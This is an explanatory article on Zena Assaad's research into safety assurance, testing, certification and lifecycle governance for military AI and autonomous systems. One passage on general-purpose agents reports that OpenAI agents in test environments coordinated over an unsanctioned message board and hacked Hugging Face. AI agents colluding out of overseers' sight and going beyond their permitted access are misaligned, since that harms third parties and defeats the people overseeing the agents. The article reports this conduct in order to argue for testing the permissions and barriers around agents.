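# Zena Assaad on safety regulation and assurance frameworks for military autonomous systems

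## What is safety assurance, and how does Assaad relate it to ethics principles?

Zena Assaad is an Australian engineer who studies how to show that autonomous and AI-enabled systems are safe enough to use, especially in armed forces. She argues that military AI should be held to the same engineering discipline as aircraft and conventional weapons, from first plan to retirement, with changes where AI requires them. She has written much of this work with lawyers, ethicists and military researchers.

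Zena Assaad is an associate professor in the School of Engineering at the Australian National University (ANU), according to her author page at Just Security, an online forum on law and national security that has published two of her articles. She has held fellowships with Trusted Autonomous Systems, an Australian defence research centre, and with the Australian Army Research Centre. She founded and chairs Australia's community of practice for research on uncrewed aircraft and advanced air mobility, which includes air taxis. She also sits on the expert advisory group of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government set up in 2023. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies published the commission's report, *Responsible by Design*, in 2025.

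### The terms

Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, Assaad defines safety as freedom from harm or other undesirable outcomes. Assaad's 2024 policy brief, *Trustworthy Autonomy and AI in Safety-Critical Domains*, words the last part as "unintended outcomes". The choice of word matters for weapons because they are meant to cause harm, so the safety of a missile has to mean freedom from harm beyond what its users lawfully intend. The brief does not include that qualification, and it defines harm broadly, to include psychological, social, economic and political damage as well as injury.

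A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, serious injury, major damage to property or environmental harm. In *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025), Assaad and Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, classify every military weapon system as safety-critical. They also count decision-support systems as AI-enabled weapon systems, although this software only analyses data and offers information or recommendations to a human decision maker. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) traces such software to the 1970s, when it ran on intricate decision trees that people wrote by hand. Developers now train it on large datasets, so nobody writes the rule linking an intelligence report to a recommendation.

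Human-machine teaming means people and machines exchanging information and working interdependently towards a shared goal. In *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article for the Australian Army Journal, Assaad prefers to call the goals "aligned" rather than "shared", because a soldier has a largely qualitative operational purpose, while a machine optimises a mathematical function that its developers have to make serve that purpose. Pressing a button and reading a dial is only interaction, with little uncertainty on either side, whereas teammates depend on each other's information, and an error in one place can spread and grow through the rest of the team. She therefore wants the information that passes between teammates to be assured, as well as the machines.

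### From "be reliable" to a certificate

Safety assurance is the set of measures and evidence that engineers use to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An aircraft makes the idea easier to see. In the same article Assaad points out that aviation regulators require real-time assurance of positioning data, against standard numerical measures. Suppose, then, a small drone that navigates by satellite. (The numbers that follow are invented, and the example is not hers.)

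"Be reliable" is a principle, and engineers can't test a drone against it until they turn it into a measurable requirement. For example, a requirement might state that the drone shall determine its position to within ten metres for 95 per cent of its flying time, and shall warn its pilot within six seconds whenever it cannot. Engineers then fly the drone over a surveyed course, between tall buildings and under jamming, and compare its reported position with its actual position. If the results meet the requirement, they have verified the drone against its specification. They also need to validate it, which means checking that it is suitable for its intended use, such as whether ten metres is accurate enough for flying down a street eight metres wide. A drone can pass verification and still be useless or dangerous for the job. Engineers call the whole activity testing, evaluation, verification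 and validation (TEVV).

Certification is the last step, in which an authority examines the records and formally decides whether the drone meets the set requirements. The approval may cover only daylight flights over farmland if the evidence is limited to those conditions. That evidence may no longer be enough once software changes, sensors wear or someone starts flying at night. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a paper on US defence systems, accordingly divides the work into preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it.

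In *From code to command*, a 2025 podcast interview, Assaad told Miah Hammond-Errey that a drone is essentially an aircraft, and that regulators have decades of experience with aircraft. They start from a system they know and fill the gaps that autonomy creates. *The New Iron Triangle*, from the Washington advocacy group ARI, makes the same comparison. It cites American airworthiness certification as proof that reliability mandates and innovation can coexist, and proposes "a vendor certification of AI reliability testing" for the Pentagon. If that means vendors would certify their own products, the proposal leaves out much of what makes an aircraft certificate valuable, which is that someone other than the manufacturer decides whether to grant it.

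### Trust as something to calibrate

*Ethics and Safety of Human-Machine Teaming*, a 2023 paper by Assaad and Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken, defines trust as confidence in a system's reliability when people use it as intended. Assaad's later work uses the same wording, both in the 2024 brief and in *Meaningful Human Command*, a chapter by Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) on how soldiers should direct robots.

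The definition is usefully narrow because an engineer can compare confidence in reliability with a measured failure rate, but has no test for trust in the ordinary sense of a moral relation between people. By specifying intended use, it also ties that confidence to a stated purpose, as a certificate ties permission to a kind of flight. As the brief notes, machines cannot trust, so any measure has to work on the people. Hepworth and colleagues agree that the mutual trust between a commander and a subordinate is unlikely to carry over to a machine, though a commander can gain confidence in how a machine behaves.

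Operators can have too much or too little trust in this sense. With over-trust, the operator assumes that the output is correct and stops noticing errors and malfunctions. With under-trust, the operator ignores or misuses a system that works. Hepworth and colleagues add that under-trust often increases the operator's workload. The aim is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how well the system actually performs.

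People do not learn to calibrate their trust in a tool just by getting used to it. Assaad told Hammond-Errey that confidence in any technology comes from a history of use, and gave the example of Google Maps, which once sent drivers on bizarre U-turns but improved and gained their trust. A tool that works 95 per cent of the time, she said, will naturally earn a high level of confidence. She is surely right about how people come to trust tools, but a targeting aid that is wrong one time in twenty would earn the same confidence from its operators, and that error rate is terrible for choosing whom to strike. Because familiarity produces trust whether or not the system deserves it, assurance has to supply the reasons for trust separately.

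### The 2024 brief

Assaad wrote the brief after a June 2024 workshop that ANU ran with the Defence Science and Technology Group, the research arm of Australia's defence department. The participants came from Defence, the defence industry and academia. They wanted to know how to put theory about safe and trusted autonomy into practice.

The brief's main observation is that the law requires safety assurance for safety-critical systems but neither requires nor rewards assurance of trustworthiness, which is broader. Without a mandate, there is less incentive to provide this broader assurance, and it depends entirely on norms. Because regulation has historically lagged behind technology, Assaad suggests looking for non-legal pressure in the meantime, and gives car safety as an example. ANCAP, which rates new cars in Australia and New Zealand, is not a regulator, and its ratings are voluntary.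 She says the ratings still made cars safer because manufacturers competed for them and buyers could understand them.

Car safety ratings are a good example of a standard that works without a law, but it is much less certain that a similar rating would work for weapons. Car ratings work because millions of customers can compare them and buy a different car. A defence ministry is often the only buyer in its country and may classify the test results, and the civilians most exposed to a bad targeting system do not choose it. A voluntary rating might still influence procurement officers if the ministry told them to use it. The brief does not work out how a rating would overcome these differences.

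Disputed definitions are the other obstacle. Engineers in different fields broadly agree on what safety means but differ over how to assure it. They do not agree on what trust means, and according to the brief, arguments over semantics have stalled work on implementation. The brief recommends an agreed vocabulary for trust in each context. It also recommends a taxonomy, for each context, of autonomous and AI-enabled capabilities and their limits, so that very different systems do not fall under one blanket rule. The public should be better educated about what the systems can do, so that its trust better matches their actual capabilities. People from many disciplines, including users, should design the outputs together.

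None of these is a test, threshold or rule that a regulator could enforce. They are preliminary steps towards such measures, and that preliminary work is still incomplete. In October 2026, Warner and Romansky made much the same complaint about missing definitions in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*.

The brief is also a record of opinion. According to its disclaimer, the content summarises views from the workshop, and references mark whatever Assaad added. The sentence on what the law requires has no reference, so it should be read as the participants' view. They were well placed to know, but nobody at the workshop measured whether assured systems do less harm than others, or whether ratings would change what a military buys.

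### Why not the same engineering?

In November 2025, Assaad and Dorsey asked why militaries apply systems engineering practices less extensively to AI-enabled decision-support and autonomous weapon systems than to conventional weapons.

Assaad and Dorsey's explanation is mostly about incentives. Technology companies have moved into defence work and brought with them a habit of releasing early and repairing later. That habit is tolerable in an office product, but the first error in a weapon may kill someone, and a software update may be hard to deliver after deployment. Buyers also press for speed. Assaad and Dorsey report that developers have frequently sidelined or bypassed TEVV, and that some defend this by calling the older practices unfit for complex AI. They agree that TEVV needs amending for AI but deny that this makes it useless. This is a change in emphasis from the 2024 brief, which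 listed "legacy practices" among the obstacles to safety because they leave little room for uncertainty. The two positions are compatible, since a method can be partly outdated and still much better than nothing, but in the later paper Assaad and Dorsey are plainly more worried about militaries dropping the method than about their clinging to it.

The paper's evidence that militaries have skipped this engineering is limited. Its main case is Gaza, where it relies on reports that Israeli forces used systems called Lavender and Gospel to generate large numbers of targets, and that technical inaccuracies contributed to civilian harm. Assaad acknowledged to Hammond-Errey that there is no actual evidence beyond such reports. Outsiders have not seen the development records, which is where missing tests would show. The paper also concedes that either system could in principle satisfy an Article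 36 review, the legal review of new weapons required by Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and that the difficulty lies more in how forces use the systems, and how fast. If so, skipped engineering explains only part of the harm. The rest comes from operators and commanders, and better TEVV would address it only if the tests covered use at that speed.

Other writers have reached a similar conclusion. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that critics of the AI arms race had overlooked how shifting risk thresholds weaken long-established safety-engineering principles. Under those principles, many AI systems would count as unsafe and insecure for military use. Assaad returned to the subject when she edited, with Dorsey and Neil Renic, a special issue of the Australian Army Journal from the Australian Army Research Centre, titled *Safety, Legal and Ethical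 Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The three editors ask whether existing technical safeguards are sufficient or need reform, and who bears the consequences of a greater appetite for risk. They accept that Australia faces hard trade-offs, but not that these justify abandoning safety. Assaad also wrote an article for the issue with Adam Hepworth, "AI-DSS and the Erosion of Technical Integrity".

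### What ethics principles are for

A defender of ethics principles could reply that engineers should use them to decide which requirements to write, and that "be reliable" was never meant to serve as a test. Hepworth and colleagues list the usual principles in government policies on responsible AI: that a system be ethical, equitable, traceable, explainable and governable. "Traceable" leads fairly directly to a requirement that the software log each recommendation and the data behind it.

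Australia has examples of this working. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) describes Athena AI, a targeting aid that identifies people and objects that forces may not attack. A small company built it with Trusted Autonomous Systems, where Assaad has held a fellowship. The company's engineers worked through repeated versions with philosophers, military ethicists and legal researchers, turning the legal and moral principle that some people must not be attacked into a function of the software. DSTG's *Case Study* applied the same method to a command system that did not yet exist, in which one operator would manage several uncrewed vehicles, to find the ethical risks while the design could still be changed.

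Assaad agrees with much of this. She and Dorsey want ethics and law built into the design from the start, where technically possible, with explainability and auditability as design requirements. The Athena team also fits the brief's call for many disciplines to work together. But she objects to stopping at principles. Athena AI's stated purpose, for example, is to improve humanitarian outcomes. Assurance would also require establishing how often it misses a protected person, in what light and through how much smoke, and who decided that the miss rate was acceptable.

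Governments sometimes endorse assurance as a principle without providing the means to carry it out. An American example from June 2026, which is not one of Assaad's, is National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to War on the Rocks, a defence affairs site, the memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars and called for AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but it assigned the work to no office, directed no money to it, and required new models to be deployed within a month.

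Assaad's confidence in engineering also has limits. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Assaad and Dorsey observe that developers rarely build safeguards for that judgement into a system's architecture, and that doing so is arguably impossible. No requirement like the ten-metre one exists for it. In such cases, they want the commander to keep the judgement and militaries to reject any system that cannot support lawful use for its intended purpose.

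## Does AI make established safety engineering unusable?

Developers who skip TEVV sometimes say that AI is too complex for it. Whether they are right depends on what TEVV needs to work.

In *Technology and tactics* (2026), Assaad and Elizabeth Williams, a nuclear physicist at ANU, write that safety engineers traditionally foresee the harms a system could do over its whole life, put measures in place against them, and only then let it operate. For example, engineers expect the bearing in a reactor's cooling pump to seize eventually, so they install a second pump, and the plant may not start until both work. Every step relies on prediction. Engineers can't install a backup against a failure they haven't thought of, or judge whether one backup is enough without knowing roughly how often pumps fail.

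Assaad and Williams argue that AI makes harm harder to predict, and they sort the reasons into interactive and nonlinear complexity, software complexity, and dynamic complexity. They do not conclude that established safety engineering is useless, and they still want experts to review a system's safety before anyone uses it.

### A decision-support system for going to war

Assaad and Williams's main example is a thought experiment about an AI system that helps a government decide whether to go to war. They had to invent it because, as far as they know, no state uses AI-enabled decision support for this purpose, except indirectly through intelligence work. The system is not a weapon, and nobody has built or tested it. They drew partly on the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and the Petrov incident of 1983, in which a Soviet officer correctly judged that a warning of an American missile attack was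 false.

In the imagined system, sensors spread over a wide area detect missile launches, weapons fire and heavier traffic on strategic routes. Models trained on labelled examples compare this data with peacetime patterns and flag anything unusual. Other models, trained without labels, look for outliers in intelligence reports, news, policy briefs and transcripts. Both sets of results go into a threat analysis for the decision maker. A third set of models combines that analysis with maps, records of military resources and data on the adversary's movements to propose strategies for using force. The decision maker also has human advisers and can ignore both the analysis and the proposed strategies.

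The weak point is the data on movements. People collected and labelled it for civilian purposes, presumably in peacetime, as they reportedly did with the data for Israel's Lavender. A leader would consult the system in a crisis, when the adversary behaves in ways that the peacetime data does not contain. The models may put enemy forces in the wrong place, mispredict their next move and propose a plan based on both mistakes.

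In this layout, the threat analysis reaches the decision maker both directly and as part of the proposed strategy, so a single false alarm can look like two findings that agree. Assaad and Williams do not spell out this additional problem.

### Three kinds of complexity

Interactive complexity comes from parts that depend on one another. An AI-enabled system contains code, sensors and algorithms, and relies on outside networks and user input. An error in one of these can cause errors in others. As an illustration not taken from the article, a system with n parts has n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 parts have 45 pairs and 20 parts have 190. Doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of pairs in which one part might disrupt the other. In practice, designers can keep many parts from affecting each other, and much of safety engineering consists of doing so.

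Nonlinear complexity means that a fault may show up far from its cause and look different there. Assaad told Hammond-Errey about a British air traffic system that, by her account, went down because of one incorrect waypoint in an aircraft's route. Investigators took a long time to find the error. If engineers cannot find the point of failure, she said, they cannot easily decide where to put the backup. In the imagined system, an error that nobody can locate may misinform a leader, who then uses force needlessly.

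Her other example was the CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update to security software disrupted airports around the world. AI was not the cause in either case. They show that interactive and nonlinear complexity is an old problem in software, which AI makes worse. Safety engineers were working on it long before weapons used neural networks.

Software complexity, as Assaad and Williams use the term, is closer to a problem that AI itself introduces. It comes from models that learn and whose outputs are statistical predictions. Engineers cannot always predict what such a model will produce or explain how it produced it. The harm is a loss of knowledge. For example, an officer who gets a surprising warning cannot tell whether it is an error or a correctly detected rare event, and may trust the system too much or too little. A leader also has to justify the decision legally and morally,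 which is hard without knowing what the recommendation was based on.

They illustrate the point with Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer aboard a submarine when American depth charges exploded around it during the Cuban Missile Crisis. They argue that the crew would have launched a nuclear torpedo if he had interpreted the explosions differently.

Developers can remove some of this unpredictability. They can fix a model's parameters before deployment, so that it stops learning, and can usually make it give the same output for the same input. But they cannot control which inputs it receives in use, and a fixed model can still go badly wrong on inputs unlike its training data.

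Dynamic complexity concerns speed and scale. AI develops faster than safety rules do, and developers reuse datasets and models in settings far from their original ones. Technology companies send much of their labelling work to Kenya, India and the Philippines, where workers may have to label data about places they do not know. Data also goes out of date when politics changes. In the imagined system, sensors and news sources report with different delays, so the threat analysis may combine data from different moments and present it as the current situation. In *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, Assaad writes that if one machine returns its data in 10 minutes and another in 30, the gap can make the information unusable in a safety-critical setting.

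This last category mixes very different problems. Engineers can deal with delays by time-stamping data and rejecting whatever is too old, but they have no comparable fix for a slow legislature.

### What testing can still show

Assaad and Williams warn that some of the imagined system's errors would be untestable until a leader had to act on its advice. A standard piece of statistics, which they do not use, helps to show when that is true. Suppose engineers want to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. They need about 3,000 independent trials with no failures at all. (A system that fails exactly once in 1,000 uses still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials cleanly.)

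Engineers can test the system without knowing how it works internally. The trials must be independent, so 3,000 video frames from one flight may provide little more evidence than a single trial. The trials must also represent the conditions in which people will use the system.

Testing a small drone's navigation over three thousand clean runs takes a lot of flying but is feasible. A targeting aid is much harder to test. Assaad and Dorsey point out that it is almost impossible to assemble a dataset covering every aspect of a battlefield, and that simulations cannot fully reproduce its changing conditions. Three thousand clean runs in a simulator are therefore good evidence of how the aid performs in the simulator, but weaker evidence of how it would perform in battle. For advice on whether to start a war, there is hardly anything to sample, because there have been only a handful of nuclear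 crises and no two were much alike.

Testing fails when nobody can sample the conditions of use, not simply because a system uses AI. It would also have failed for a program written by hand in the 1970s to advise on nuclear war.

### How tight is the bound?

Another reason Assaad thinks engineers can still plan is that an AI-enabled system can be unpredictable only within the limits of its functions (its role or purpose) and its capabilities (what it is able to do). For this idea, the 2026 article cites her seven-page workshop paper, *A proposed risk categorisation model for human-machine teaming* (2022), which sorted physical and psychosocial risks using five principles: adaptability, goals, communication, ethics and trust. In the Army journal article, she applies the same claim to robots that change their order of movement as conditions change.

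The idea is useful for a machine with one job. An unarmed survey drone may take a strange route, but it cannot fly further than its battery allows or fire a weapon. An engineer can therefore plan for the worst case without predicting the route.

A system's capabilities do limit how people can use it, but that is close to a truism, and it helps only if someone can list the capabilities. The system's purpose is a much weaker limit. Assaad herself told Hammond-Errey that people use all technologies in unintended ways, and wondered why her car can do 200 kilometres an hour when no road in Australia allows it.

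General-purpose AI agents loosen the bound further. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, defines an agent as software that uses a large language model to plan and carry out self-directed actions towards goals that people specify. An agent that can write code and reach a network can do nearly anything that code can do there, and nobody can list it all in advance. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises August findings by the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research on one such case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board and coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

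For agents like these, the bound is only as reliable as the permissions and barriers around them, and engineers have to test those too. Assaad's claim is too general to describe all AI, but it is good guidance for designers, who can limit what a machine is able to do until they can plan for the worst case.

### Teams and swarms

Many machines working together are harder to predict than one, and Assaad proposes methods for dealing with this problem as well as explaining it. The Army journal article concerns the Australian Army's hyper-teaming project, in which air and land robots search an area for targets and report to soldiers. She starts by asking whether a swarm is one agent or many. The answer determines what commanders have to monitor.

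In the Australian Army Research Centre's *Conceptualising Agency in Swarms*, Assaad examines a 2023 Army demonstration with two drone swarms, one for surveillance and one for jamming enemy communications. If each surveillance drone has its own patch of ground and a failed drone's patch goes unsurveyed, she treats the swarm as a set of individual agents with local goals. If the other drones can reorganise themselves to cover the gap, which engineers call self-healing, she treats the whole swarm as one agent with one global goal.

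She then says that a goal should be specific, state whether it is local or global, have a time limit and be measurable. For the surveillance swarm, a measurable goal would give the exact coordinates of the area and the type and quantity of information required. The Army journal article adds that the measure must give a yes-or-no answer, so that a commander can say whether the swarm has achieved the goal.

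The wider framework in that article adapts the five principles of the 2022 model. It keeps goals and communication but replaces adaptability, ethics and trust with agency, information and interdependence. The step most relevant to interactive complexity is to map which team members depend on which, then mark and monitor the points where one failure would stop others from doing their jobs. A commander with 190 possible pairs therefore does not have to study them all equally. This applies ordinary safety engineering to a new kind of team, and it is good evidence that the older discipline is still useful.

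The method is still a proposal, and neither article reports a trial of it. Assaad also admits that some safety-critical functions may need a human check, which will be particularly hard to maintain in real time across many machines. Self-healing creates another problem, which she does not address, because drones that cover for a lost neighbour fly routes that nobody assigned to them. A swarm of 20 can lose three drones in 1,140 different ways, and testing each drone separately would reveal little about how the swarm would respond. A Gradient Institute report on civilian software, described in Scoop's *Research Identifies Emerging Risks When Businesses Deploy Multiple AI Agents*, similarly found that groups of AI agents can fail in ways that tests on single agents do not reveal.

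### Too opaque to regulate?

Assaad told Hammond-Errey that in international forums on AI regulation, many people say they can't regulate these systems because they don't know how the systems work. She thinks this claim is easy to hide behind. She said an air of mystery encourages people to adopt the technology. Technical people like her then have to explain how regulation could work and that the systems are less opaque than others make them seem.

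Yet in the same interview she said that most AI-enabled systems are "quite opaque", and that with some of them nobody could work out how they got from one point to another, even by looking inside. The 2026 article goes further, claiming that the more intelligent a system is, the less anyone knows about how it produces its outputs. These statements are hard to reconcile with the claim that the opacity is largely an illusion.

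Her reply works better if one separates two things that people may not know. Developers know how they built a model, what data they used and how it did in tests. They often do not know why it gave one particular output. A regulator can write rules about the building and testing without an answer to the second question, much as medicines regulators approve some drugs on the strength of trials although nobody fully understands how they work. (The comparison is not Assaad's.)

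Interpretability research tries to explain what goes on inside a model, but it has not solved the problem because no one can yet fully explain how a large model works.

Opacity can also justify a rule. Assaad said that in medicine, nobody can install an opaque system and then shrug off its opacity. She called the military "a gray zone" because it is already secretive, but she and Dorsey were firmer later that year, writing that black-box models nobody can interrogate are ill-suited to military decisions. A regulator can refuse to approve such a model without understanding how it works.

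### Too slow, or out of date?

Assaad and Dorsey do not name the people who call TEVV unfit for modern AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* quotes JD Vance, the American vice president, who said in 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, but he was dismissing worries about AI safety in general and did not mention TEVV.

*Beyond Human Error*, from the US Naval Postgraduate School's robotics research programme, CRUSER, makes a more technical criticism. It says that current assurance methods, such as the Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, "do not rise to this challenge" where people team up with advanced autonomous machines. According to CRUSER, no method yet connects the behaviour that engineers want from the whole system to software requirements they can formally verify. But CRUSER wants better assurance, because commanders remain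 responsible for what happens and will avoid even advanced machines that they do not trust.

Assaad and Dorsey reply that militaries should amend TEVV rather than drop it. That is a good answer to anyone who says the old methods are worthless, but a weaker answer to the complaint about time, because 3,000 flights take a long time and people can also die when a useful defensive system arrives late. Assaad and Dorsey do not weigh that harm. Assaad acknowledged a similar problem to Hammond-Errey when she said that Australia's aversion to risk slows its adoption of AI and its development of its own, and leaves it relying on other countries' systems.

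Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who wrote *Safety Co-Option*, are stricter. They accept that engineers adapt their methods to each new technology, but they object to moving the risk threshold, the level of risk above which someone has to act. They point to Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped found risk analysis, as an example to follow. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the risks people accept in everyday life. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should measure a risk and let others decide how much of it society will accept. He worked during a nuclear arms race, so Khlaaf and Myers West see no reason why competition with China should excuse lower standards now.

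They also reject general benchmarks as evidence. Aviation authorities approve a particular design against particular requirements, and no test exists for vehicles in general. A model's score on puzzles is therefore weak evidence that it is fit for command and control.

The opacity problem looks more serious from the numbers they cite than from Assaad's podcast reply. Engineers use a scale of four safety integrity levels, and one failure in 1,000 demands is the boundary between levels 2 and 3. Level 4, the strictest, starts at one in 10,000, and showing that by testing alone would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. For such targets, engineers usually analyse the design as well as running tests, but they can analyse very little of a black box's design. Regulators can still regulate an opaque system, but they may never be able to certify it for the most dangerous jobs.

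Assaad allows more flexibility in risk thresholds than Khlaaf and Myers West do. Civil engineers commonly reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, and the Army journal article says that what counts as practicable will differ in the military, where risk thresholds are "more nuanced". That is probably true of any armed force at war. But the article does not say how far the thresholds may move or who may move them, so a programme office in a hurry could read it as permission to accept more risk.

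## How would a military AI system be assured throughout its life?

Many people besides the builders keep an airliner safe. In *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI*, Assaad and Hepworth (2025) count an airliner's designers, manufacturers, regulators, maintainers and pilots as parts of one system, because the aircraft cannot operate without them. Assaad and Hepworth, an Australian Army officer who runs the office that brings robots into the force, want militaries to treat AI the same way.

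American aviation regulation already works this way. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), the federal regulator certifies individual products, personnel, and the practices of designers, producers, maintainers and operators. Assaad and Hepworth's list leaves out accident investigators, who in the United States work for a separate agency with no stake in defending the original certificate. Their findings lead to changes in design, maintenance and training.

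Aviation has no ready-made certification for AI that militaries could adopt. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* predicts that manufacturers will first seek approval for narrow functions that engineers can thoroughly verify, and that more advanced uses will have to wait for breakthroughs in verification. For now, militaries can copy how aviation divides up the work, but they will have to develop many of the tests themselves.

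### From nine stages to four

Assaad's lifecycle comes from *A Framework for Human Decision-Making*, a 2024 white paper from IEEE SA, the standards arm of the engineering body IEEE. The paper's guidance is voluntary. The lifecycle has nine stages, and five activities recur throughout them: evaluating legal, ethical and policy concerns; assigning responsibility and passing on knowledge; preparing the people involved; test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), together with monitoring, updates and maintenance; and assessing risk.

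Assaad and Hepworth cut the nine stages to four: plan, design, develop and deploy. They kept only three of the recurring activities, those on legal requirements, people and risk, and left ethics out of their note because they considered it too broad and subjective. Assaad and Dorsey later used the same four stages, which they say cover all nine, and added ethics back.

The short version is easier to remember and to match to the way militaries choose targets. But it puts TEVV mainly under "develop", whereas TEVV recurs throughout the IEEE framework, so a hurried project manager could conclude that testing ends with development. Assaad and Dorsey stress that it continues through software updates.

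### One targeting aid, from plan to deployment

Suppose an army wants software that searches drone video for enemy artillery and marks likely guns for an analyst. (The aid and its numbers are invented. The kinds of evidence come from Assaad's papers with Hepworth and Dorsey.)

In the planning stage, the army writes down the aid's permitted use, which is marking artillery in open country by day, and its prohibited uses, such as marking people. Lawyers list the laws that apply. Where no rule exists, the team adopts a technical standard in the meantime. The file must also include a first risk assessment and a training plan for everyone involved, including maintainers and developers.

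In the design stage, engineers turn that scope into requirements. The aid must find nine in ten guns, and at most one in 50 of its marks may be wrong. It must show the analyst the video behind each mark, for explainability, and log the analyst's answer, for auditability. If nobody answers, nothing further happens, a rule Assaad and Hepworth set for the command-and-control system in their example. The evidence at this stage is the specification, a legal check for each type of drone and a more detailed risk assessment.

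In the development stage, the army tests the detector alone and then the whole system. The detector might pass on clean video but miss guns once the radio link has compressed the picture. Analysts and commanders also take part in the trials. If analysts approve most of the false marks that testers plant, the system has failed, however good the detector is. At this stage the army needs test results at both levels, proof that the training works and revised estimates of each risk.

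Before deployment, the army assesses the risks of using the aid on a particular front. It keeps records of operators' technical and legal training and of maintainers' qualifications, and it plans to re-certify the model as conditions change. For example, results from trials in August may not hold for guns under snow in December.

At every stage, someone has to be named as responsible for each task, and the army keeps the logs and records of key decisions.

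Assaad and Hepworth's example shows how to apply their model. They write that it demonstrates the model's effectiveness, but the system in the example is imaginary, so it cannot show that applying the model prevents accidents. They also list kinds of evidence without setting a minimum standard, so a team could produce every document and still field a bad detector.

Assaad and Dorsey define a lifecycle as running from inception to decommissioning, but none of their four stages deals with decommissioning. To retire the artillery aid, someone would have to remove old copies from every laptop, decide whether another project may reuse the model, and preserve the logs in case investigators need them. The *AutoPractices toolkit*, a guide to military AI from the University of Southern Denmark, covers retirement in its ninth stage, "Review, reuse, and/or retire".

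### Article 36 and the targeting cycle

Article 36 requires states that have joined Additional Protocol I to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own reviews and need not publish them. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol. Assaad and Dorsey say the duty is arguably customary law and would therefore bind both countries anyway, but acknowledge that scholars debate this.

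Militaries use the joint targeting cycle to move from an objective to a strike and then to an assessment of the result. Assaad and Dorsey want transparency, auditability and human control at four points in the cycle: target development, target validation, engagement and post-strike assessment. Analysts develop a target by gathering intelligence on it, then validate it by confirming that it is what they think it is and that attacking it would be lawful. The artillery aid would help with development, but whether a strike is lawful depends heavily on validation.

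This explains why Assaad and Dorsey concede that Lavender and Gospel could pass a formal review. Software that suggests targets for officers to check is not unlawful in itself, but it becomes dangerous when it suggests more targets than they can check. In April 2024, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they had often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked. Reviewers who looked only at the software would not learn how little time officers spent on each check.

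The Israeli military disputes this description. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own directives. It has described Gospel as a tool that recommends targets to human analysts. Assaad and Dorsey do not report the military's response. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says that the organisation has documented Israel's use of automated tools in Gaza, some of which use AI, and assessed the risks to civilians.

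Much of the disagreement is about what officers did with the tools, and outsiders lack the targeting records that could settle it. The legal argument holds even if Israel's description is accurate. A database with a compulsory human check would probably pass a review, and whether each attack was lawful would then depend on whether the officers actually made the check.

### New software and new uses

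A review covers a system only as it was on one date. If developers later retrain the artillery aid on winter footage, it may find more guns in snow but start missing guns in mud that it used to find, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) therefore requires testers to check existing behaviours as well as new ones after an update.

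People can also put a system to a new use without changing its code. Project Maven, an American military programme, began as a video-analysis tool, and its operators experimented with it until they were using it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey call this "intention creep". The approval for video analysis may not cover targeting, so lawyers would have to review the system again.

Maven is hard to cover with a procedure that depends on developers reporting changes, because operators can find new uses for it without a software update. Someone therefore has to monitor how operators use the system. Assaad and Dorsey call for continuous or repeated reviews. A full legal review of every weekly patch would be unworkable, but they leave the details to future research, including how to decide which updates are too small to need a review.

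### A safety review that can end in refusal

Assaad and Williams make four recommendations for anyone using AI to help decide whether to go to war. Most of them would apply equally well to a targeting aid.

The most important is a formal safety review by trained experts. The experts may decide that the project should not proceed. Otherwise they set out the measures that would make use safe, and name the events in the system's life that would trigger a new assessment. For the artillery aid, these might be a retrained model, a new front or a run of false marks. Assaad and Williams also recommend that:

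- the assessment take in security, trust and liability as well as technical faults;
- organisations document the roles of people and machines, make sure that users understand them, and train those users;
- states adopt policies that support safety, which may include an independent regulator, with nuclear power as one possible model.

The option to refuse is a late addition. *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Erskine's 2025 submission to the United Nations, included an earlier version of the recommendations. In that version, experts assessed the risks so that others could mitigate them, but there was no provision for stopping. The change matters because experts who can only recommend mitigations have to assume that the system will go ahead.

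The proposal for a regulator is much vaguer. The regulator would make sure that experts conduct the reviews properly and that organisations apply the mitigations. Assaad and Williams do not say whether it could overrule a defence ministry that wanted to proceed anyway, and without that power it would be more of an auditor than a nuclear regulator. They do not mention a closer precedent in Australia, where a 2024 law set up a separate safety regulator for the country's future nuclear-powered submarines, which are among the most secret military equipment.

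### What defence ministries already require

Parts of this already exist in Australian policy. The Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), released in March 2026, require an identifiable Accountable Officer for an AI capability at each point in its life. Before the job passes to someone else, the outgoing officer must document and communicate the risks and limitations. Staff must seek legal advice on AI in weapons as early as possible, including on whether later stages will need their own Article 36 reviews.

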